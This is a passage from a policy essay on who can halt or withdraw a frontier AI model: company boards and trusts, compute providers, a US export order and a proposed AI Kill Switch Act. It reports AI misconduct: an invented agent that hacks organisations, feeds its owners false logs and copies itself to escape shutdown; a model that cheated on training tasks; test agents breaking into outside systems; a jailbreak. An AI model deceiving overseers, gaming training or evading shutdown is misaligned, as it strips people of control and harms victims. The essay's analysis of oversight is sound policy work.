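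The founders can't remove the Trust's directors with their share alone, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Critics had suspected something similar for years. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. The filing makes the Trust look less powerless than that, since outside investors alone can't outvote it, but it still depends on the goodwill of the people it is supposed to supervise.

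### Who decides at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it by appointing and removing its directors. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for commitments. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.

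On paper this is a stronger check than any at Anthropic, because the committee can overrule management on a particular model without first replacing anyone. But its express power is to halt a release. Withdrawing a model that is already running might count as one of the safety measures the committee can require, or it might go beyond the most drastic measure the undertakings mention, and nobody appears to have tested this.

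The committee is also less separate from the company than its place in the Foundation suggests. At the time of the restructuring, all of the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Below the committee, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, management makes release decisions on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse them. It seems the board could also reverse a decision to keep a model running.

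Google DeepMind has no comparable outside check. It is a unit of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. DeepMind's leaders can hold back a model, but Google's management can overrule them. Google also runs the products and the cloud service through which people use the model. Alphabet's board can dismiss the managers, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes that elect the board.

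At Meta and xAI, one person decides. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its votes, so he could vote out directors who defied him. Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Either man could have a hosted model turned off within hours, or keep one running over everyone else's objections. But Zuckerberg couldn't recall the open-weight models Meta has already released.

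| Developer | Who can halt a release | Who can withdraw a running model | Who can dismiss whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust where marginal risk is a major argument | The same two people, under general wording; the board, by instructing the chief executive | The Trust removes most directors; the board dismisses the chief executive |
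| OpenAI | Management; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Management; the board; the committee's power is unclear | The Foundation removes directors; the board dismisses the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | DeepMind's leaders; Google's management | Google's management | Alphabet's board dismisses management; Page and Brin can outvote other shareholders in electing the board |

All of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement under which each company should have four layers of control, including a board committee. Perez points out that the accord contains nothing about stopping an AI system. At Meta or xAI, the committee would also answer to a board that one man can replace.

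### What the safety frameworks cover

Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, a policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with an older and broader Microsoft standard. Perez concluded that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running, but the comparison left out Meta and xAI.

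Under Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 from April 2026, the only response to an unacceptable risk is not to deploy the model. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, has a rule about building models, under which the company commits to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Microsoft's standard comes closest to a rule for shutting down a deployed system, although it dates from 2022. Microsoft's developers must describe how to turn features off and how long that takes to reach every user. If evidence shows that a system isn't fit for its purpose, discontinuing it is one of three permitted responses.

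Perez's finding holds for Anthropic, but only narrowly. Anthropic's current policy has no withdrawal procedure, no event that triggers one and no deadline. But its Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model and explain whether the company should "continue AI development and deployment", so the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must reconsider the question at least twice a year. In an appendix, Anthropic also writes that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

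The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, set out what the company would do if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had. Anthropic would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some responses. If those weren't enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. If the danger was theft, it would delete the weights. Anthropic also promised to run exercises and to prepare for severe jailbreaks, including by restricting access in emergencies. The company expected to need the harshest steps only rarely, and the current version includes none of them.

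For its last few months, the deletion clause was in force alongside Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of its released models. Anthropic could not have kept both commitments if the clause had required it to delete a released model. The rewritten policy dropped the commitment to delete, which removed the conflict.

Anthropic says it made the rewrite because one company can't make the world safe by stopping alone. If careful developers pause while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument about training new models, but a much weaker reason to drop a promise to withdraw a running model whose safeguards have failed. The company could fall back on an older model and keep doing research in the meantime. It might lose customers, but it wouldn't have to give up its technical lead.

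Developers have paused or reversed work on their models without a rule requiring it. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and continued the rest in isolated test environments. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had partly undone a training run in February, after finding that the model had learned to cheat on its training tasks, and had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had disclosed neither step at the time. All three cases, which Perez reports, concern development, and none involved taking a product away from paying customers.

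A written rule adds an obligation that someone can point to. Under the old policy, an Anthropic employee who saw the company keep an inadequately protected model in service could have reported a breach of a specific promise, and the policy provided a route for such reports to reach the board. That route still exists, but the policy now makes very few commitments about models in service.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a commitment that is missing from the frameworks Perez compared. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model "as necessary" if its systemic risks are not acceptable. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so four of the main developers have made this commitment.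 Meta refused to sign. As Perez notes, however, each signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable. A developer that judged its own model's risks unacceptable would probably be trying to shut the model down anyway.

### How far a board could go

If the board thinks the company must withdraw a model and the chief executive won't do it, the board formally has the final say. The directors of a Delaware corporation can instruct the chief executive and dismiss one who refuses. The directors of a public benefit corporation have even more discretion. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's board could fire its chief executive and win in court even if it openly expected shareholders to lose a fortune. It would only have to show that it had weighed their interests by a reasonable process.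 The commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

The practical obstacles look bigger than the legal ones. The board may not know about a problem, since management writes the risk assessments and, at Anthropic, usually shares them after the decision. The directors also have to be willing to act against people they work with. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is a director and his sister Daniela chairs the board. A dismissal also may not last. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

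In such a dispute at Anthropic, the directors chosen by the Trust might vote to withdraw the model and, if Amodei refused, replace him with someone who would do it. The founders can't use their special share to vote those directors out. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, they would need the employees' support against the Trust to reverse the decision. The engineers who would have to carry out the withdrawal are employees too, so they could probably decide the outcome.

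All of this would take days, and the model would keep running in the meantime. A chief executive who wanted to withdraw a model against the board's wishes could do so far more easily. The model could be off before the directors met, and to reverse the decision they would have to order someone to turn a supposedly dangerous system back on.

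## The view that whoever runs the computers decides

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from other companies, so a chief executive who refuses to withdraw a model still largely depends on those companies to run it. If a compute provider turns off its machines, every model on them stops, whatever the developer's board or founders want.

The case for this view starts with the scarcity of computing capacity. A frontier model with millions of users needs whole buildings full of specialised chips, and only a few companies own enough of these. A developer that loses a large supplier can't quickly find another, but the supplier has less to fear from losing the developer. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that the capacity it rents to Anthropic "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if the contract ended, according to Cape Fear Advisors'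 *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

A compute provider can also act without the developer's help. A board has to instruct a chief executive, and a regulator has to order someone else to act, but the owner of a data centre can send a technician to switch off the machines. Ansari, drawing on work by Lennart Heim and colleagues, describes compute providers as intermediaries that could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules. A government could deal much more easily with a handful of these companies than with every business that uses a model.

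### Several suppliers for one model

Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and two smaller companies, Nscale and Lambda. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the company's commitments for future cloud computing at $475 billion or more. Microsoft and Amazon both offer OpenAI's models, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI had also signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave.

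Google runs its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, but it also pays SpaceX $920 million a month for extra capacity, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). SpaceX owns xAI and the Colossus data centres built for xAI's models. SpaceX now makes more than half its money from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

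| Developer | Who runs the computers | If one outside supplier stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda | Less capacity, but the others carry on |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others | Less capacity, but the others carry on |
| Google | Google itself, with some capacity from SpaceX | Google's own data centres carry on |
| xAI | SpaceX, its owner | SpaceX's own data centres carry on |

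For Google and xAI, the developer and the main compute provider have the same owner, so this view adds little to the previous one. It matters most for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both spread their models over several compute providers.

Amazon, for example, could cut Anthropic off in two ways. It sells access to Claude through Bedrock, and it could remove a model it considered dangerous much as it removes old ones. Customers could still reach that model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Amazon also rents machines to Anthropic. If Amazon switched those off, Anthropic would have less computing power but would still decide which models to drop. It could move the disputed model to its remaining machines and retire an older one, or make every customer wait longer for an answer.

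Anthropic would struggle to replace a supplier as big as SpaceX at short notice. That contract is worth up to $120.5 billion, roughly a quarter of the commitments that Kahn reports. But a single model doesn't need all of a company's computers. Forkast, a financial news site, argues that Anthropic has arranged its supply so that no one landlord, cloud company or chip maker controls the bottleneck. That seems right about switching off a particular model, though a supplier could still seriously damage the business. Suppliers can't easily get the power to switch off a model as shareholders, either. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries almost no voting rights.

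To stop one Claude model everywhere against Anthropic's wishes, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and any smaller supplier with a copy would all have to act at about the same time. These companies compete with each other and, in several cases, with Anthropic. An agreement among them to stop serving a rival could lead to an antitrust suit. A government could order them all to act, but then the government would be deciding.

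A small developer that rents everything from one cloud company is in a much weaker position. It would go offline as soon as that company suspended its account, and it might have no copy of its software ready to run anywhere else.

### The switch in the contract

The big cloud companies' standard contracts all let them cut customers off. AWS has long been able to suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice, if the customer's activity threatens the security of AWS or anyone else, or could make AWS liable. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Google Cloud usually gives customers 24 hours to stop breaking its acceptable-use policy, but can suspend them at once to protect its systems or obey the law. Microsoft can also suspend customers of Azure, its cloud service, for breaking its acceptable-use policy, though it promises to suspend no more of the service than it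 needs to.

A model that helps people break into computers could plausibly count as a security risk to others under the terms for ordinary customers. But developers that spend tens of billions of dollars negotiate their own contracts and publish very little of them, so it is unclear whether Amazon or Microsoft could suspend Anthropic or OpenAI as easily as it could suspend a small business.

The SpaceX contract is a partial exception, because both companies have had to describe it to investors. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and after the first three months either side could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies later enlarged the deal. According to Anthropic's October filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes, the full price is about $3.1 billion a month, and the first date for giving notice is delayed to January 2027 under one agreement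 and March 2027 under the other.

So SpaceX cannot use this option at the end of 2026, and it could not recover any of the machines this way before April 2027. Even then, 90 days is a long time in an emergency, and it is longer than the 60 days' minimum notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has claimed a broader right. In posts reprinted by the programmer Willison, Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' press release contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. It would be unwise to count this as a working way to shut down the AI without confirmation.

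The confirmed exit looks more useful for bargaining than for safety, since none of the following reasons for ending the contract involves a dangerous model. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could cancel when computing power is scarce, then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would lose income if computing power became cheap, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk has also said SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if supply gets very tight, while promising Anthropic a reasonable way out.

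Customers must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* before using a model that Google has designated as "Advanced AI". Ansari lists Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and newer versions of Claude Opus among these models, and counts the addendum's consent and revocation procedures as part of Google's off-switch. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days, which gives it some evidence if it suspects misuse.

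These terms can help Google deal with a customer it distrusts. They don't settle whether Google may withdraw Claude from all its customers, which is a matter between Google and Anthropic. People who use Claude through Google must also follow Anthropic's commercial terms.

Ansari defines a complete off-switch as one that lets a company slow down access, suspend a particular customer, retire a model on a published timetable, and shut down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari examined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS and found that each has only parts of this. Anthropic's safeguards team can slow, suspend and eventually terminate access for customers who break its rules. For OpenAI and AWS, the evidence is mainly that they warn customers before retiring models. Ansari gives no example of a procedure for shutting down a whole platform in a catastrophe.

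Ansari still rates the off-switch as ready for use, provided that the company serving the model cooperates. Ansari rates the off-switch inadequate against a highly skilled opponent who can retrain the model, although controls outside the model, such as blocking its connection to customers, may still work. The need for cooperation is a problem for the view that compute providers decide, because the switch belongs to the company serving the model and is of little use to anyone else if that company doesn't want to press it.

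### What cloud companies have done

AWS showed in January 2021 that a cloud company can take a well-known service offline almost at once. After the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline and sued. A judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host.

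Parler's loss of its cloud hosting is the best precedent for the view, but Parler was an easy customer to drop. It depended heavily on a single cloud company, had little money, and had already been removed from Apple's and Google's app stores. A frontier developer is much less likely to lose all its suppliers. If it did, it would find it much harder to come back than Parler, which needed only ordinary servers that many smaller firms could provide.

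Microsoft acted more slowly and more narrowly in 2025. On August 6 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft commissioned an outside review, and on September 25 it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Other services to the Israeli military continued. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first report.

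Microsoft ran the computers, but journalists had publicly reported what the customer was doing before Microsoft acted. Microsoft said its review had relied on business records and that it had not looked at the customer's content. Most customers want that privacy, and a developer renting machines for its models would want it too. As a result, a compute provider that could stop a model in minutes may have no independent way of knowing that it should.

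Amazon knew about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026 because its own researchers had found it. It warned Anthropic and then the government. There is no public sign that Amazon withdrew the model from its cloud on its own initiative or threatened to cut off Anthropic's machines.

Amazon has not given its reasons for going to the government, but the choice made sense because a single government letter could cover every way of getting to the model. If Amazon had removed Fable 5 from its own cloud, people could still have used it through Anthropic. Cutting off Anthropic's rented machines would have disrupted Claude for customers who had never used Fable 5, including Amazon's own. It would also have hurt a company Amazon had invested in, and it might have breached a contract.

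Amazon also sells its own AI models. If it had cut off Anthropic, people would have asked whether it was protecting the public or hurting a competitor. After the order, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI made a similar point about industry in general, saying in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the referee should not also be a player. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have the same conflict of interest.

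SpaceX has continued to serve Anthropic even though Musk has publicly attacked Claude as "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, 2026), and the two companies expanded their contract over the same months. These compute providers have the most obvious means of switching off a frontier model, but none is known to have done so against the developer's wishes. Since nobody has seen one try, it is hard to say how Anthropic or OpenAI would respond.

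### From monitoring to the power grid

In its simplest form, the view is that someone can always pull the plug. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what would happen if US authorities tried. It concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system that acts on its own, and it arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six rungs.

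| Rung | Action | Who would take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the activity | Developer or the company deploying the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords and keys | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
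| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

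The paper illustrates this with an invented case. A mid-sized company licenses a closed frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends its owners false logs, so their monitoring shows nothing unusual.

The company can't cancel all the agent's keys because the agent has created more of them under the company's verified billing account. The original developer can't help either, because its licence covers what the company may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The data centre operator may then be the only one who can stop the agent quickly.

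Compute providers and data centre companies appear on rungs 2, 4 and 5, so the ladder gives this view a good deal of support. On rung 4, a willing operator can turn off the machines without knowing anything about the model. If the operator refuses, a court order could force it to act, but that takes time.

Cutting a data centre's network connections is a poor substitute for having an operator who is willing to shut the agent down. Large data centres often have connections from several carriers, and blocking most of them would not isolate the agent. The authorities would have to find every connection and persuade or compel each company that controlled one to block it.

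Colgan and colleagues think these failures may not be independent. A capable system might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or compromise the computers used to carry it out. It might also copy itself to new machines faster than anyone could issue the orders, in which case they expect cutting the power to be of little use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in smaller and less visible places than the data centres where the model was trained.

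Their sharpest conclusion is that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough to stop such a system. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that the law makes no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site when activity on its computers is hurting people thousands of miles away.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might cut the power first and deal with the legal questions later if civilisation seemed to be at risk. They are more worried about a case like the hacking agent, which is serious enough to need stopping but not so extreme that a utility manager would feel safe ignoring the law.

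Cutting off grid power also might not work, because backup power is meant to keep the computers running without it. Utilities sometimes disconnect data centres, or ask them to disconnect, when electricity is short. The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning* reports that Entergy, a utility, warned Amazon that it would have to disconnect Amazon's Mississippi data centres at peak times. In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

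A data centre can run on backup power for days. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* describes how data centres near a substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, did so after a fire there in the summer of 2025. Several days would give an AI agent plenty of time to copy itself elsewhere.

Some new data centres will barely need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyses infrastructure risk, tracks 12 projects that rely mainly on their own power, with a combined announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. These plans are running into trouble. In New Mexico, the state's top land official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply a large Oracle campus, part of its Stargate partnership with OpenAI. The rejection may delay the site for years, but blocking a pipeline before construction is different from being able to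 stop a model once the site is running.

Unlike the electricity company, the data centre operator controls the generators as well as the connection to the grid. Its staff can turn off both, or switch off only the servers running the model and leave everyone else's running. An official trying to stop a model from outside the building would therefore do better to persuade the operator than to call the electricity company.

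## The view that the United States government decides

A government can get a model shut down without controlling the company's computers if it can punish the company for refusing. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within five hours Anthropic had turned off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It complied even though it thought the order was wrong and had spent much of that day resisting a request to do the same thing.

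The case for Washington also rests on where the companies are based. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, as are Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own many of the data centres that run their models. A cloud company that wants to stop a customer's model has to consider its contracts and the risk of antitrust suits. A federal order removes most of those worries, because the company can tell its customers and shareholders that it had no choice. The government also kept the models off the market. Fable 5 returned only after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and there is no public record of any other outside body keeping a frontier model off the market worldwide against its developer's wishes.

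It is less clear that Commerce had the legal power it used, or that the same letter would work on a company that contested it.

### How the export order worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Most of these rules use public lists, so a company can look up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence.

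In June 2026, no export control list covered AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had added the weights of advanced models to one, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department therefore used an "is informed" letter, which can cover items that are not on a list. The department can send these letters privately, without publishing a draft or waiting for comments.

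Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers with possible links to weapons programmes, and a public rule often follows. The Anthropic letter named no customer and covered every foreign person in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

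The legal provisions in the letter don't fit that breadth very well. Bloomberg reported the letter's contents on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines them. One provision concerns military-intelligence users and uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, without explaining which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The other allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That description seems to fit a frontier model much better, but the provision is still a power over exports.

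The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which counts sharing controlled technology with them as an export.

Formally, Anthropic only had to get a licence. Commerce could have granted one for some users and refused it for others, which is roughly what it did in its letter of June 26, when it let about a hundred organisations use Mythos 5 again. But a company that carries on without a licence risks prosecution, and a wilful violation of the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison, which a board can't budget for as it could for a fine.

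### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server in the United States and text comes back. Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic has exported anything.

Three days after Anthropic received the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the legal framework for it "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He distinguished three things that the government might be trying to control.

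The government might be controlling access to the weights. They are the clearest case of "technology", but ordinary users never receive them. Such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers who would have to fix the safeguards.

The government might be controlling dangerous answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and tools for cyberattacks can be controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build one might count as technology. On this theory, a ban on all foreign use is a precaution, and whether it is justified depends on how well Anthropic's filters work.

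The government might instead be controlling any use of the running model. Rozenshtein doubted that the law goes this far, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to some remote use, which suggests that not everyone agreed the law already covered it.

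The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and in a 2016 rule BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Someone using Fable 5 doesn't see the model's weights, source code or design.

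Commerce's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract Claude's abilities this way, so it would find it awkward to argue that access alone transfers none of them.

The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one. This is a good argument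 about the current regulations but a less convincing reason to leave them unchanged, since distillation may well transfer more of what matters than reverse engineering does.

The theory about dangerous answers also looks weaker now than when Rozenshtein proposed it. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name. It didn't mention individual answers or specify which controlled items they might help someone make. Rozenshtein, writing the day before Bloomberg reported the text, couldn't have known this. So the "plausible" reading depends largely on a theory that Commerce doesn't seem to have used, and the two analyses disagree less than they first appear to.

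The essay is less persuasive when it suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the regulations' exemption for software that has already been widely disseminated. If users never receive the model, as the essay argues elsewhere, it is odd to say that Anthropic has disseminated it to them.

The government could have tried a different law, the economic emergencies statute behind the Treasury's sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions already cover some cloud services, so the statute can cover services, which the export rules may not. However, it contains an exception for "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this route even weaker.

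Commerce has the weaker argument under the text of the rules, at least for ordinary users, but that made no difference in June. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before any court had ruled. A developer that receives a legally doubtful order can obey at once or risk prosecution while the dispute is resolved, and nearly any company will obey. The power therefore works best for a suspension of a few weeks. If the government tried to keep a profitable model off the market for a year, the developer would have the time and motive to challenge the order in court.

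### Influence without an order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that the order asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely, and to help choose "trusted partners" who will get early access. Participation is voluntary. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the order explicitly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

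*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argued on June 8 that the executive order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Four days later, Commerce used its discretion to impose a licence requirement on one company in a private letter.

OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, with no legal order. On June 12, by contrast, several hours of requests had not persuaded Anthropic to withdraw a model. Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than postponing one, because it breaks products that customers have already built, whereas a delay disappoints people who were looking forward to the release. OpenAI's delay is therefore good evidence that the government can influence when a model comes out, but much weaker evidence that a request alone could remove one.

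The voluntary arrangements grew over the following months, mostly out of public view. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process that could affect how companies develop and use advanced AI. Many of its details were confidential.

The public part was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the main developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light document that Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their tools don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also said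 he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

The accord contains nothing about stopping a model. The most relevant part may be its vague reference to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord and called it only "a start".

By October 13 the administration had a framework for reviewing models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework de facto licensing and lists things outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

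"De facto licensing" is a strong term for an arrangement that companies join voluntarily, but it makes more sense after the events of June. Every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can send a letter on a Friday afternoon and that the recipient will probably have to obey before its legality is settled. Developers therefore have a good reason to cooperate with a request, even if nobody mentions such a letter.

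This influence mostly concerns releases, but it could make later shutdowns better informed. Officials who have spent 30 days testing a model should be able to judge a jailbreak report more quickly than officials who have never seen the model. The June case is discouraging, however. Commerce issued its order three days after Fable 5 launched, even though the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic.

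### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June, days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published the essay calling for a power to block or reverse the deployment of dangerous models. Rozenshtein quotes two conditions from it: a third-party assessment must show that the risks are unacceptable, and there must be "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Commerce exercised something like the power Amodei had asked for, but without a published assessment or any of those protections.

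Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Lieu argues that in June the federal government "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" and had no defined risk thresholds or intermediate options.

The July 13 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off particular users, and shut it down completely.

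The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. First, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
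- The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from whatever is meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- People lose control of the system, for example because it pursues a goal of its own, changes its safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights without permission.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to keep the weights and the records of what the system did, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. Because the company would have to keep the weights, the government could order it to suspend a model or restrict access to it, but not to delete the model.

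A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

This bill probably would not have allowed the June order. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model, and the bill excludes what happens in structured testing. Nobody had died, there was no public evidence of large losses, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The government was concerned about what attackers might do next, but the bill requires that an incident "has occurred".

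The break-in at Hugging Face in July looks like a much better fit, but OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion protects it, and the government would answer that the agents were no longer in a test once they were inside somebody else's systems. The government's reading is more sensible, but a law for emergencies shouldn't leave room for this dispute.

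The revenue threshold has a similar problem. A model released three days ago earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If the $500 million has to come from that model alone, the bill doesn't cover new frontier models, which are the ones people understand least. If it can come from any of the company's large models, the bill does cover them. The Secretary could clarify this, because the bill requires regular updates to the definitions.

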